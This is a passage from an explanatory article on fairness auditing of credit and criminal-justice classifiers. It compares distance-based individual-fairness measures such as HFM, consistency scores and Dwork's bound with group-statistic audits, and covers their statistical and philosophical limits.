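where *c* depends on the dimension and the size of the surface. Suppose two groups have exactly the same distribution, so that the true distance between them is zero. One has 30 people and the other 170, roughly the sizes of the two age groups in Bian and Luo's credit test set. The table gives the average distance to the nearest member of a group on a surface of size 1, ignoring its edges.

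| Intrinsic dimension | Nearest of 30 people | Nearest of 170 people | Nearest of 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

None of these distances reflects a difference between the groups. In two dimensions, multiplying the smaller group by 100 cuts the error by nine-tenths, but in ten dimensions it cuts it by little more than a third. Photographs are worse. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* cites an estimate of 25 to 40 for the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, a large collection of images. At 25, halving the error would take about 34 million times as many photographs. (Real records cluster, so the table's assumption of an even spread, which the proof for ApproxDist shares, is only a rough guide.)

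A small minority group makes the problem worse, because everyone in the majority must be matched to one of only a few people. In five dimensions, the average nearest-neighbour distance rises from 0.26 with two groups of 100 people to 0.32 with groups of 30 and 170, even though the distributions are the same. An auditor who compares results for sex and age in one dataset could therefore conclude that age separates people more, when the difference arises only because one age group is smaller.

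To check whether sparse sampling alone could produce the distance, the auditor can shuffle the group labels, keeping the group sizes the same, and recompute the distance many times. If the real distance is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, sparse sampling is enough to explain it. With a small sample, such as 30 people, the check can easily miss a real difference because the shuffled distances will vary a great deal.

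### Overlap between the groups

More records don't help if one group contains people with no counterparts in the other. Suppose every applicant over 60 has paid off a mortgage and nobody under 30 has. If a model favours the older applicants, its predictions might depend on age or on the mortgage, and comparing pairs of applicants can't show which. Software can still measure the distance to the nearest person in the other group, so it will report a result without warning.

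One check is to train a classifier to predict group membership from the other features. Among people to whom it accurately assigns a 0.99 probability of belonging to one group, about 1 in 100 belong to the other, so comparisons between the groups there depend on that small minority. The auditor can restrict the assessment to people with less extreme probabilities, but should then report how many people this leaves out, because the conclusion doesn't cover them.

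Adding features reduces overlap. Ten features with five categories each allow 9.8 million combinations, far more than most lenders have applicants. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) describes the extreme case. Suppose the records contain something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, and the metric puts any two different records at distance 1. No two predictions can differ by more than 1, so every model satisfies individual fairness. At the other extreme, if the records contain nothing that distinguishes anyone, only a model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies it.

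Räz argues that the problem is general, though few auditors would use fingerprints or such a crude metric. Suppose two borrowers count as the same only if they have exactly the same true chance of default given their records. When records are detailed, few pairs will meet that condition, so requiring equal treatment for those pairs forbids very little. The key factor is how much weight the metric gives to features that single people out. An auditor who deletes such features will find more counterparts, but some may seem alike only because the data no longer show how they differ.

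Räz also shows how a model can exploit a lack of overlap in scores. Suppose a fair model scores applicants out of 100, and most members of one group score between 50 and 60. Someone changes the scores by this rule:

- below 50, leave the score alone
- from 50 to 60, replace *x* with 100 − *x*
- above 60, subtract 20.

The rule never increases the difference between two scores, so the new model satisfies individual fairness if the old one did. But an applicant who had 50 still has 50, while one who had 60 now has 40. With a cutoff of 45, the lender approves the weaker half of the group and refuses the stronger half. It also refuses anyone from other groups who originally scored between 60 and 65. If few people did, the rule harms one group almost exclusively, and measuring distances between similar people will not reveal the harm. Approval rates might reveal it, and checking whether the scores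 still rank people by their ability to repay would too.

### Scaling and encoding

Ana earns $40,000 and has been in her job for 2 years. Ben earns $42,000 and has been in his for 6 years. Carl earns $60,000 and has been in his for 3 years. Whether Ben or Carl is more like Ana depends on the units. In the last two rows of the table, each difference is divided by the range of that feature among all applicants. At first, incomes range from $20,000 to $120,000 and time in the job ranges from 0 to 40 years.

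| Scaling | Ana to Ben | Ana to Carl | Nearest to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars and years | 2,000 | 20,000 | Ben |
| Thousands of dollars and months | 48.0 | 23.3 | Carl |
| Share of each range | 0.102 | 0.202 | Ben |
| Share of each range, after someone earning $1,020,000 applies | 0.100 | 0.032 | Carl |

In the fourth row, Ana, Ben and Carl are unchanged, but one rich applicant has widened the income range tenfold, which makes the $20,000 between Ana and Carl look trivial. If the model approves Ana and Carl and refuses Ben, it seems to have treated similar people differently according to the distances in the third row, but not according to those in the fourth.

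Categories have to go on the same scale as numbers. If Ana and Ben also differ in marital status, and each status has its own column, the distance between them rises from 0.102 to 1.418. That one difference outweighs the gap between the highest and lowest incomes in the data, which is 1. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses Gower's similarity, a standard formula for mixed data that is less extreme. The formula scores a numerical difference as a share of the range and a categorical one as 0 or 1, then takes a weighted average. With equal weights, a different marital status counts as much as the whole range of incomes. Using the original ranges, and assuming Ana and Carl have the same status, Ben is nearer to Ana than Carl is only if marital status has less than 0.105 times the weight of income.

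There is no standard measure of similarity. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) lists studies that measured it by the largest difference on any one feature, by weighted straight-line distance, by whether people had the same label, and by whether they matched on everything except sensitive features. Learning the weights from human judgments replaces the analyst's choice with that of the people making those judgments. However the weights are chosen, an auditor can recompute the result under several defensible scalings and report the whole range. A finding of discrimination that holds under all of them is much stronger than one that appears only under a particular scaling, such as income measured in dollars.

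### The consistency score

Small errors in the records can also change who is nearest. This affects any assessment based on neighbours, and the most common of these is the nearest-neighbour consistency score. The software toolkit AIF360 defines it as

consistency = 1 − (1/*n*) × (sum over *i* of |*ŷᵢ* − the average *ŷ* among *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours|).

A score of 1 means that each person's prediction equals the average prediction for their neighbours. If a model approves a woman and only 6 of her 10 nearest neighbours, she contributes a deviation of 0.4. AIF360 uses five neighbours by default, while *iFair* (2018) uses ten.

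*iFair* averages the differences between a person's prediction and each neighbour's, while AIF360 compares the person's prediction with the neighbours' average. The two formulas agree for yes-or-no predictions but can differ for probabilities. If a person has a probability of 0.5 and two neighbours have 0.1 and 0.9, the deviation is 0 under AIF360's formula and 0.4 under iFair's. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses the score for its simplicity but cites a concern that such averaging can hide unfairness to individuals. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) treats consistency as a relaxation of pairwise fairness. Deviations are small when neighbours receive similar predictions, but they can also be small when those predictions differ.

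The score can also miss blatant discrimination against a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants belong to a minority, both groups have the same finances, and the model refuses everyone in the minority and approves everyone else. About 98% of any applicant's neighbours are in the majority. The deviation is therefore about 0.98 for each refused applicant and 0.02 for each approved one, so the average is 0.039 and the consistency is 0.96. A model that refused 2% of applicants at random would get the same score.

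The distances also depend on whether the features include the sensitive attribute. *iFair* leaves it out when finding neighbours. If an auditor includes sex as a column with enough weight, all of a woman's nearest neighbours may be women. In that case, a model that approves every man and refuses every woman scores a perfect 1.

### Stable neighbourhoods

Binita Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, asks when small errors leave a person's neighbours unchanged. (This is a different Maity from the one behind the gradient-flow test.) Let γ be the gap between a person's farthest neighbour and nearest non-neighbour:

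γ = (distance to the nearest non-neighbour) − (distance to the farthest neighbour).

Suppose every record may move by up to ε. The distance between two people can then change by at most 2ε, because each of them can move by ε. In the worst case, the farthest neighbour ends up 2ε farther away and the nearest non-neighbour 2ε closer, so the gap shrinks by 4ε. If

γ > 4ε,

the person is certain to keep the same *k* neighbours.

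For example, suppose a person is at 0 on a line, with one neighbour at −0.10 and the nearest non-neighbour at 0.16. The gap between the two distances is 0.06. If each position can be off by 0.01, the gap can shrink by at most 0.04, so the neighbour stays closer. If each can be off by 0.02, the gap can shrink by 0.08. If the person moves to 0.02, the neighbour to −0.12 and the non-neighbour to 0.14, the neighbour is now 0.14 away and the non-neighbour 0.12. The gap has changed by the full 4ε, so the condition cannot use a smaller multiple of ε.

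When a person's consistency score is an ordinary average over ten neighbours, replacing one neighbour changes the score by at most 0.1. Maity defines audit volatility as the average size of such changes over repeated random errors. The model's predictions stay fixed, so any volatility comes from the audit.

The experiments used a logistic regression, ten neighbours and three datasets: COMPAS, Adult (the income data that Bian and Luo also used) and Bank (data on a bank's marketing campaigns). The table gives the largest changes Maity observed with ε = 0.05.

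| Dataset | Largest change in a distance (limit 0.10) | Largest fall in a gap (limit 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Bank | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| COMPAS | 0.066 | 0.025 |

All the figures are within the limits, as Maity's proof guarantees, so the differences between datasets are more informative. COMPAS was the least stable, with neighbourhoods that changed substantially more than those of Adult and Bank. Maity attributes this to smaller gaps. Audit volatility closely followed the number of replaced neighbours under four kinds of random error. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about a neighbour-based result on COMPAS than on Adult.

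The audit was also more stable when it took the median across neighbours, or discarded the most extreme neighbours before averaging, than when it used only the worst neighbour. But the worst neighbour may be the one person whom the model treated differently, and a median is stable partly because such people have little effect on it. Low volatility alone doesn't show that an audit is good, because a model that refuses everyone has a volatility of zero.

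The guarantee fails when people are tied for the last places among the neighbours. Suppose an approved applicant has 3 exact duplicates, and 40 other people differ from the applicant on one category, so each is 1.41 away. To make up ten neighbours, the software has to choose 7 of the 40, perhaps by their order in the file. The farthest neighbour and the nearest non-neighbour are then equally far away, so γ = 0. The theorem requires γ to be greater than 4ε, so it cannot apply here, however small ε is.

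How ties are broken can change the consistency score a lot, even when the data has no errors. Suppose the model approves the 3 duplicates and 20 of the 40 others. Depending on how the file is sorted, the 7 chosen from those 40 could all be approved or all be refused, which would make the applicant's consistency 1 or 0.3. Counting all 43 people as neighbours gives 23/43 ≈ 0.53 regardless of order. Ties may account for part of the COMPAS result, since many features in that data are categories or small whole numbers.

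Categorical features also make it hard to choose ε. A value of 0.05 makes sense for a small error in income, but a marital status is either recorded correctly or not. An error in marital status moves a record by 1.41, and the theorem covers an error that large only if the gap is more than 5.66. For such features, an auditor can do better by switching a realistic share of entries at random and checking how often the conclusion changes.

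### What the records leave out

Distances may measure the wrong thing even if they are stable, well scaled and computed between many people whose data overlap. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's knowledge of a job. The observed space contains what is recorded, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the outcomes. A model's inputs come only from the observed space, but the paper's definition of fairness requires that people who are close in the construct space receive similar outcomes.

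Nobody can measure distances in the construct space directly, so any claim about fairness needs an assumption about that space. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions that usually go unstated.

The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that the distance between two people in the records is nearly the same as the true distance between them. Under this assumption, giving similar outcomes to people with similar records guarantees fairness.

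The "we're all equal" assumption is that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so the Wasserstein distance between them is close to zero. Any larger distance between the groups in the records comes from faults in the records or from circumstances for which people shouldn't be held responsible. Under this assumption, equalising outcomes between groups guarantees that the process doesn't discriminate. If the assumption is false, equalising outcomes disadvantages the better-qualified group.

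The same distance can lead to opposite findings, depending on which of the two assumptions an auditor makes. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of true credit scores, but the credit file leaves out rent payments, which lowers every recorded score in one group by 10 points. An auditor who believes the records will treat the 10-point gap as a real difference that justifies different predictions. An auditor who believes the groups are equal will treat it as the size of the file's bias.

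Nearest-neighbour comparisons also fail here. They match a person in the first group whose recorded score is 60 but whose true score is 70 with a person in the other group whose recorded and true scores are both 60. A model that treats the two alike passes the test, even though it underrates the first person. The auditor would have to compare people whose recorded scores are 10 points apart, which requires knowing about the missing rent payments.

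HFM relies on both assumptions. It treats the distance between groups in the recorded data as bias, which makes sense if the groups are really equal. It also uses this distance as the baseline for judging a model, which makes sense if the records are accurate, but in that case the distance isn't bias.

The choice also depends on what a decision is for, so two colleges could choose differently given the same applicants and exam scores. A college that wants applicants with the highest achievement today might accept the scores at face value. One that wants to reward potential at birth might assume that social classes are equal in potential and attribute any gap between their scores to schooling.

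Outcomes sometimes provide a partial check on the records. If borrowers with a recorded score of 60 in one group repay as often as borrowers with a score of 70 in the other, the records understate the first group's reliability. This check works only for people who received loans, and only when the outcome is trustworthy, which an arrest record may not be.

### Whether similarity already contains the answer

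Fleisher has a deeper objection, which would apply even with perfect records. Two universities might use models trained on their past admissions. The first model favours white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market makes black students less likely to succeed. The second has learned an affirmative action policy that adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both models use race, and for each we could write a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. To say that only the first is unfair, we need a moral judgment about when race is relevant, which the metric can record but not supply. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because we have to know what is fair before we can say who is similar.

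A good reply, which Fleisher calls promising, is to give up on the definition and defend the metric as a way to collect moral judgments and apply them consistently. A regulator might decide that income matters, postcode doesn't, and a year of experience counts as much as some amount of training. The distance rule then checks whether a model respects those decisions for a million applicants, which would otherwise be hard. Writing the judgments down also lets other people dispute them.

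Fleisher doubts that this always works, because some values may have no common measure. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has a record of charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points. The committee agrees that this improves her application but still can't choose. If we measure each application by its distance from an ideal one, and being unable to choose means that the distances are equal, then Claire's distance must equal Bridget's both before and after the retake. But the improvement must also have reduced Claire's distance, so the two can't be equal both times.

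This shows that no single number can represent the committee's values exactly, but that is less of a problem for an audit, because individual fairness only sets an upper limit on how differently a model may treat two people. Whether the metric puts Bridget and Claire 0.05 or 0.06 apart hardly matters if the model gives one a 90% chance of admission and the other 20%. A rough metric is good enough for finding large differences in treatment, but not for settling close cases.

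The reply works only if somebody has made the judgments, but many geometric assessments take their distances from default settings. In the example of Ana and Ben, Gower's formula with equal weights made a difference in marital status count as much as the gap between the lowest and highest incomes, and no lender, regulator or applicant had decided that it should.

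## How do these assessments compare with group-statistic audits?

A group-statistic audit needs no metric, so it avoids most of these problems. But it and a comparison of neighbours can each miss discrimination that the other would reveal. Suppose two lenders each receive applications from 100 reds and 100 blues, who fall into a salaried cluster and a self-employed one. Everyone within a cluster has the same finances, and in each cluster half of the reds and half of the blues would repay.

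| Lender | Cluster | Reds approved | Blues approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Salaried | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| First | Self-employed | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Second | Salaried | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Second | Self-employed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |

The first lender approves half of each group, so its demographic parity gap is zero. Its equal opportunity and predictive parity gaps are also zero. Yet every red applicant gets the opposite decision from every blue applicant with the same finances, so HFM would be infinite.

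The second lender always treats people with the same finances alike, and its HFM is 0. But it approves 80% of reds and 20% of blues, a parity gap of 0.6. The equal opportunity gap is also 0.6, because the lender refuses 40 of the 50 blues who would repay. Self-employed applicants repay as often as salaried ones, so the lender has no good reason to refuse them. Comparing neighbours can't reveal this problem, because nobody has a neighbour in the other cluster.

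An auditor could catch the first lender with group statistics by comparing approval rates within each cluster, where they are 100% and 0%. That requires knowing which clusters to look at, and a distance is one way to find them.

### When individual fairness limits the parity gap

Dwork and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two kinds of assessment. If a model satisfies individual fairness under a metric d, its demographic parity gap cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance between the groups under d:

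|average *h* in group A − average *h* in group B| ≤ W(A, B),

where *h*(*x*) is the model's probability of a yes for person *x*.

The proof uses a transport plan π. Because the plan uses up everyone's share exactly once, the difference between the two averages equals the sum of π(*a*, *b*) × (*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*)). Under individual fairness, *h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*) is at most d(*a*, *b*), so the difference is at most the sum of π(*a*, *b*) × d(*a*, *b*). This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest such sum, which is W.

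For the second lender's applicants, the optimal transport plan moves 60% of the probability mass from one cluster to the other. If the clusters are 1 apart, the earth mover's distance W is 0.6, and the lender's gap in approval rates is as large as individual fairness allows. If the clusters are 0.5 apart, W is 0.3, and approving one cluster while refusing the other violates individual fairness, because the approval probabilities differ by 1, which is more than the distance between the clusters.

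Dwork and colleagues also show that when no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair model has a parity gap of exactly W, so the bound cannot be tightened. Individual fairness therefore guarantees a small parity gap only if the groups are close together.

Auditors can use the theorem to detect unfairness to individuals from group rates. If W is 0.1 and the parity gap is 0.3, some pairs of individuals must receive predictions that differ by more than the distance between them, and the average excess under the optimal transport plan is at least 0.2. Estimates of W from small samples tend to be too high, which makes this check conservative.

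A parity gap of zero doesn't imply that a model treats individuals fairly. The first lender's groups have identical distributions, so W and the gap are both zero, but the lender is as unfair to individuals as it could be. The bound is also useless under many default metrics. Two people who differ only in marital status can already be 1.41 apart, so W can easily exceed 1, the largest possible parity gap.

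The theorem also fails for the Hausdorff distance, on which HFM is built. The second lender's groups have a Hausdorff distance of zero and a parity gap of 0.6. HFM places no limit on the difference in approval rates, although Bian and Luo intend it to reflect group fairness.

Dwork and colleagues see problems with both requiring parity and omitting it when the groups are far apart. In their example, a metric based on something like credit scores divides the population into two distant clusters. In a population of 100, the low-score cluster would hold 9 of the 10 members of a minority and 9 of the 90 other people. A lender that advertises better terms to the high-score cluster reaches 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority, which may seem fair because people in that cluster are better able to repay. But individual fairness also permits a hostile lender to show the low-score cluster an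 insulting advertisement instead, driving away most of the minority while losing little other business. Requiring parity as well would force the lender to treat almost everyone the same, regardless of their ability to repay.

Their proposed compromise requires parity, keeps individual fairness within each group, and relaxes it between groups. A transport plan matches minority members with majority members, and each minority member receives a mixture of their matches' treatments. The average violation between groups cannot exceed the plan's transport cost. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes this as sacrificing individual fairness across groups. The compromise is a reasonable way to design an affirmative action policy, but it gives up the between-group comparisons an auditor most needs to detect discrimination.

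### Is the conflict real?

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that individual and group fairness measures do not represent different principles. They seem to conflict because people usually combine them with different assumptions about why groups differ.

Suppose a college finds that one group has lower test scores. If it believes the whole difference comes from unequal circumstances, it could require demographic parity or use individual fairness with an adjusted metric. If disadvantage lowers that group's scores by 100 points on average, the metric should treat an applicant from the group with 1,500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1,600. Either choice could lead someone with a higher raw score to complain about losing a place.

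If the college instead attributes the difference to personal choices, it could compare raw scores. It could also require equal calibration, a group measure that allows admission rates to differ but requires a predicted 70% chance of graduating to be equally accurate for both groups.

| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distance on raw features | Equal calibration |
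| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

On this view, raw distances conflict with demographic parity because the two fall in different rows. A group-adjusted distance would conflict with equal calibration for the same reason. Two group measures can also conflict, as equal calibration and equal false positive rates did in the dispute over COMPAS. The rows correspond to Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions, that the records are accurate and that the groups are really equal.

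Binns also rejects the idea that only individual fairness treats people as individuals. Under any metric, a model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features, even if they differ in other ways. Individual fairness is therefore close to a group measure with very small groups.

In contrast, Xu and Strohmer (2024) prove in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that the two can conflict. Under mild assumptions, the most accurate predictions that satisfy demographic parity violate individual fairness unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. Requiring the most accurate predictions excludes trivial solutions, such as giving everyone the same prediction.

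Equalising two groups' score distributions can violate individual fairness. Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 among reds and from 0.2 to 0.6 among blues, and the groups are equal in size. The smallest change (in squared error) that equalises the distributions lowers every red's score by 0.1 and raises every blue's by 0.1. A red and a blue who both scored 0.5 now score 0.4 and 0.6. Their original scores were 0 apart, so individual fairness allows no difference between their new scores, even if we multiply all the distances by a constant.

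A looser definition, which requires only that people whose original scores are less than ε apart end up less than δ apart, can be compatible with parity. With ε = 0.05, the new scores of such people differ by less than 0.25, so the predictions pass if δ is 0.25 but not if it is 0.1. If δ is 0.1, the lender could still move each group's scores by 0.02, which would satisfy the definition and reduce the difference in average scores from 0.20 to 0.16. Xu and Strohmer prove that a partial correction of this kind is always available when ε is less than δ.

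The proof measures similarity by the original scores, which amounts to using a raw distance, so it doesn't refute Binns. If the 0.2 difference between the groups results from injustice, a red scoring 0.6 and a blue scoring 0.4 are equally qualified, and the correction gives them both 0.5. The conflict is therefore real for anyone who has chosen a raw metric, and Binns is right that it comes from the choice of metric.

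Still, the two kinds of audit aren't interchangeable, even when people agree on the cause of a disparity. The first lender satisfies demographic parity, but an adjusted metric, which is in the same row of the table, would show that it treats equally qualified people in opposite ways. Real disparities also tend to have mixed causes. A college that attributes half of the difference to circumstances can add 50 points instead of 100, whereas demographic parity and equal calibration correspond to the extremes of attributing all or none of it to circumstances.

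### HFM beside other measures

Bian and Luo tested HFM on five datasets: Ricci (promotion exam results for 118 firefighters), Credit, Income, and two sets of COMPAS records, one on reoffending and one on violent reoffending. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the records into five parts and trains five models, each tested on a different part. The learning algorithms included bagging, AdaBoost and LightGBM, which combine many simple models, and two variants designed for fairness, FairGBM and AdaFair.

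The table gives Bian and colleagues' average results for LightGBM, using the original form of HFM. For datasets with two sensitive attributes, discriminative risk is measured by changing both at once.

| Dataset and attribute | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Predictive parity gap | Discriminative risk | HFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci, race | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.0000 |
| Income, race | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.0414 |
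| Income, sex | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.0075 |
| Reoffending, sex | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.36 | −0.0040 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.36 | −0.0134 |
| Violent reoffending, sex | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.002 | −0.0107 |
| Violent reoffending, race | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.002 | −0.0150 |

On Ricci, the model approves the two racial groups at rates 31 percentage points apart, and more than half of its predictions change when race changes, yet its HFM is zero. The model's accuracy is 99.6%, so its predictions nearly copy the recorded promotions, and an exact copy always scores zero. Most of the parity gap must already be in those promotions. HFM excludes inherited disparity by design, but it also doesn't detect the model's heavy reliance on race, because the calculation deletes race before measuring any distance.

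That explanation doesn't work for reoffending by sex, where the model is right only 70% of the time. The parity gap is 0.19, discriminative risk is 0.36 and HFM is −0.004. The more likely cause of the near-zero HFM here is that its range is limited when someone is far from everyone in the other group, which can easily happen with about 400 columns. The average version, which a single outlier cannot determine, is also close to zero, at 0.005. For both versions, the standard deviation across the five folds is about twice the size of the score.

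The violent reoffending results show that group statistics can also mislead. This model gave almost everyone the same prediction, which makes the parity gap tiny whether or not the model is fair. The predictive parity gap by sex averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.55, as it would if the gap were 0 in three folds and 1 in the other two. So few people are predicted to reoffend that one or two of them can move this gap from 0 to 1.

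Bian and colleagues present these as test results, but some of the accuracy figures are consistent with predictions on the training records instead. On Credit, five test sets of 200 people would give 1,000 predictions, so the average accuracy would have to be a multiple of 0.1%. The published figure is 77.875%, which is possible with five training sets of 800. The Ricci figure equals 473 correct predictions out of 475, which is consistent with five training sets of 95, each about four-fifths of the 118 records. A model's predictions usually match the labels more closely on records it was trained on, which pushes HFM towards zero. But a second set of Ricci results, with an accuracy consistent with test sets of 23 people, has an average-version score of −0.003, so the choice of records alone doesn't explain the low scores.

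### Judging a measure without knowing the truth

Nobody knows how much these models discriminate, so Bian and Luo had to judge HFM against substitutes for that unknown value. They calculated its correlation with measures of predictive performance, such as accuracy. The correlation was stronger than for the equal opportunity and predictive parity gaps, but still not strong. We can learn little about discrimination from this, because a model's accuracy doesn't determine whether it discriminates.

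Bian and colleagues used a better substitute, the change in performance when the sensitive attributes change. For datasets with several sensitive attributes, the average version of HFM correlated with the change in accuracy about half as strongly as discriminative risk did. It correlated more strongly than discriminative risk with the change in recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds). The average version usually did better than the maximum version. Bian and colleagues conclude that HFM captures at least part of the bias.

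The change in accuracy only partly measures whether a model uses race or sex directly. In the reoffending data, 36% of predictions changed, but accuracy fell by only 10 percentage points. About 23% of predictions must have gone from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right. If those two figures had been equal, accuracy wouldn't have changed. The comparison also favours discriminative risk, which is calculated from the same altered records, and cannot detect discrimination through proxies.

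The model-selection tests have a different weakness. Bian and Luo trained a larger pool of classifiers, and used each fairness measure in turn to choose one by the lowest value of

0.05 × error rate + 0.95 × fairness score

on the training data. (A second rule used the F1 score instead of the error rate, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.) They then compared the chosen classifiers on test data. The exact and approximate versions of HFM took the first two places for accuracy, ahead of the three group gaps and discriminative risk. The researchers see this as evidence that it is useful to consider individual and group fairness together.

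A measure that hardly varies would produce the same result. Suppose model A has an error rate of 0.15, a parity gap of 0.20 and an HFM of 0.002, while model B has an error rate of 0.25, a parity gap of 0.05 and an HFM of 0.001.

| Fairness score in the rule | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0.198 | 0.060 | B |
| HFM | 0.009 | 0.013 | A |
| Always zero | 0.008 | 0.013 | A |

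With HFM, the fairness term is so small that the error rate determines which model is selected, despite having only a twentieth of the weight. A useless measure that always returned zero would select the most accurate model in the pool. The same caution applies to Bian and colleagues' finding that HFM gives better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than other measures.

The classifiers chosen with HFM did well on predictive parity but were relatively weak on the other fairness measures, especially compared with those chosen using discriminative risk. Bian and Luo reasonably attribute this weakness to HFM's focus on added bias, but that focus also means that an auditor who wants low disparities overall shouldn't use HFM to select models.

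Bian and Luo also compared HFM with two measures of individual fairness, the generalised entropy index and the Theil index. Both start from a "benefit" for each person,

*b* = *ŷ* − *y* + 1,

which is 2 for someone the model wrongly approves, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong refusal. They then measure how unequal the benefits are. If μ is the average benefit, the Theil index is

(1/*n*) × (sum over everyone of (*b*/μ) ln(*b*/μ)),

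where a benefit of 0 contributes nothing. With 10 wrong approvals and 10 wrong refusals among 100 people, μ is 1 and the index is (10 × 2 ln 2)/100 ≈ 0.14. The result is the same whether the wrong refusals are spread across both groups or all fall on one. Neither index uses a distance between people, so agreement with them doesn't show that a measure detects unequal treatment of similar people.

On both COMPAS datasets, AdaFair did well on demographic parity and equal opportunity but still showed bias on the two indices. Bian and Luo say that HFM also indicated this remaining bias. On Credit, AdaFair's demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps were both zero and its HFM was negative, but the predictive parity gap and both indices still showed bias. Bian and Luo conclude that AdaFair reduced bias but could reduce it further.

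The Credit results would look the same if AdaFair had approved every applicant. Both approval gaps would be zero, and HFM could not be positive. The predictive parity gap would equal the difference between the groups' repayment rates, and the indices would be above zero because some applicants default. We cannot tell from these scores whether AdaFair removed a disparity or stopped distinguishing between applicants.

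A more informative test would use models with a known amount of discrimination. Researchers could plant a bias, as Black and colleagues did to test FlipTest, then increase it in steps and check whether each measure rises with it.

### Differences in practice

| | Group-statistic audit | Distance-based audit |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Predictions and group membership, plus outcomes for some measures | Usually everyone's features and a justified distance as well |
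| Confidence intervals | Well understood | Manageable for averages, difficult for maximum distances |
| Effect of one unusual person | Small in large groups | Can determine a maximum distance |
| Several attributes at once | Simple to define, but some groups become very small | Depends on how the method combines them |
| Explanation | Two percentages | Pairs of similar people, or an abstract score |
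| Main opportunity for gaming | Whom to approve within each group | Which features, scaling and distance to use |

The available data often determines which method an outside auditor can use. A company may be willing to release each applicant's group, prediction and eventual outcome but not their full financial records. The auditor could then calculate all three group gaps but none of the distances. Binns also describes demographic parity as easy to apply and individual fairness as particularly difficult, because decision-makers have no clear process for choosing a metric.

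### Statistical inference for group audits

Group rates are averages, so their sampling error is easy to estimate. If a lender approves 50 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the parity gap runs from about 7 to 33 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from about 16 to 24 points.

Group-statistic audits are prone to false alarms when they test many groups. Combining race, sex and age can easily produce dozens of groups, and a test at the 5% level will wrongly flag one fair group in 20. With 58 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers methods that account for this. They need only outcomes, group membership and the model's predictions for records it did not train on.

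For each group G, the disparity is

ε(G) = (average of some measure in G) − (target value).

For example, the measure could be the false positive rate, and the target could be the rate for everybody.

Certification produces a limit on each group's disparity, with a chosen probability, such as 95%, that all the limits are correct at once. It estimates sampling error with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data.

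1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement.
2. Recalculate every group's disparity and find how far each has moved from its original value.
3. Weight these movements by group size, because small groups fluctuate more, and record the largest.
4. Repeat many times and find the value, *t*, that the largest movement exceeds in only 5% of samples.
5. Use *t* to set each group's margin of error.

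Because *t* comes from the largest movement in each sample, the limits account for all the groups at once. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin for a group with a share *p* of the records is proportional to *t*/√*p*, as long as *p* is above a chosen threshold such as 1%. A group with 4% of the records therefore has half the margin of a group with 1%. Below the threshold, the margin grows much faster as the share shrinks. A group with 0.5% has four times the margin of one with 1%, so the auditor can certify very little about groups that small.

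Flagging identifies groups with a disparity above some limit, while controlling the expected share of false flags. For example, Cherian and Candès used COMPAS scores for 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. They chose a weaker guarantee for flagging than for certification because a false flag does less harm than wrongly certifying a model as fair. Both guarantees are approximate and become exact only as the sample grows.

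Distance-based audits have comparable tools for measuring uncertainty when the result is an average over people. Discriminative risk has a simple margin of error, and the gradient-flow test has a formal significance level. Uncertainty is much harder to measure for the maximum version of HFM. A bootstrap sample omits any given person about 37% of the time, including the one applicant who determines a Hausdorff distance. When a sample omits someone's nearest counterpart, that person seems farther from the other group than they are. The HFM papers report standard deviations across five folds, which describe how much the scores vary but don't provide a confidence interval.

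### Combinations of attributes

Auditing race and sex separately can hide discrimination against a combination of the two, a problem Binns notes is called fairness gerrymandering. Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women have identical finances, and a model approves all the Black men and white women and refuses everyone else. Its approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so both parity gaps are zero. Comparing the four combined groups shows approval rates of 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for Black women and white men.

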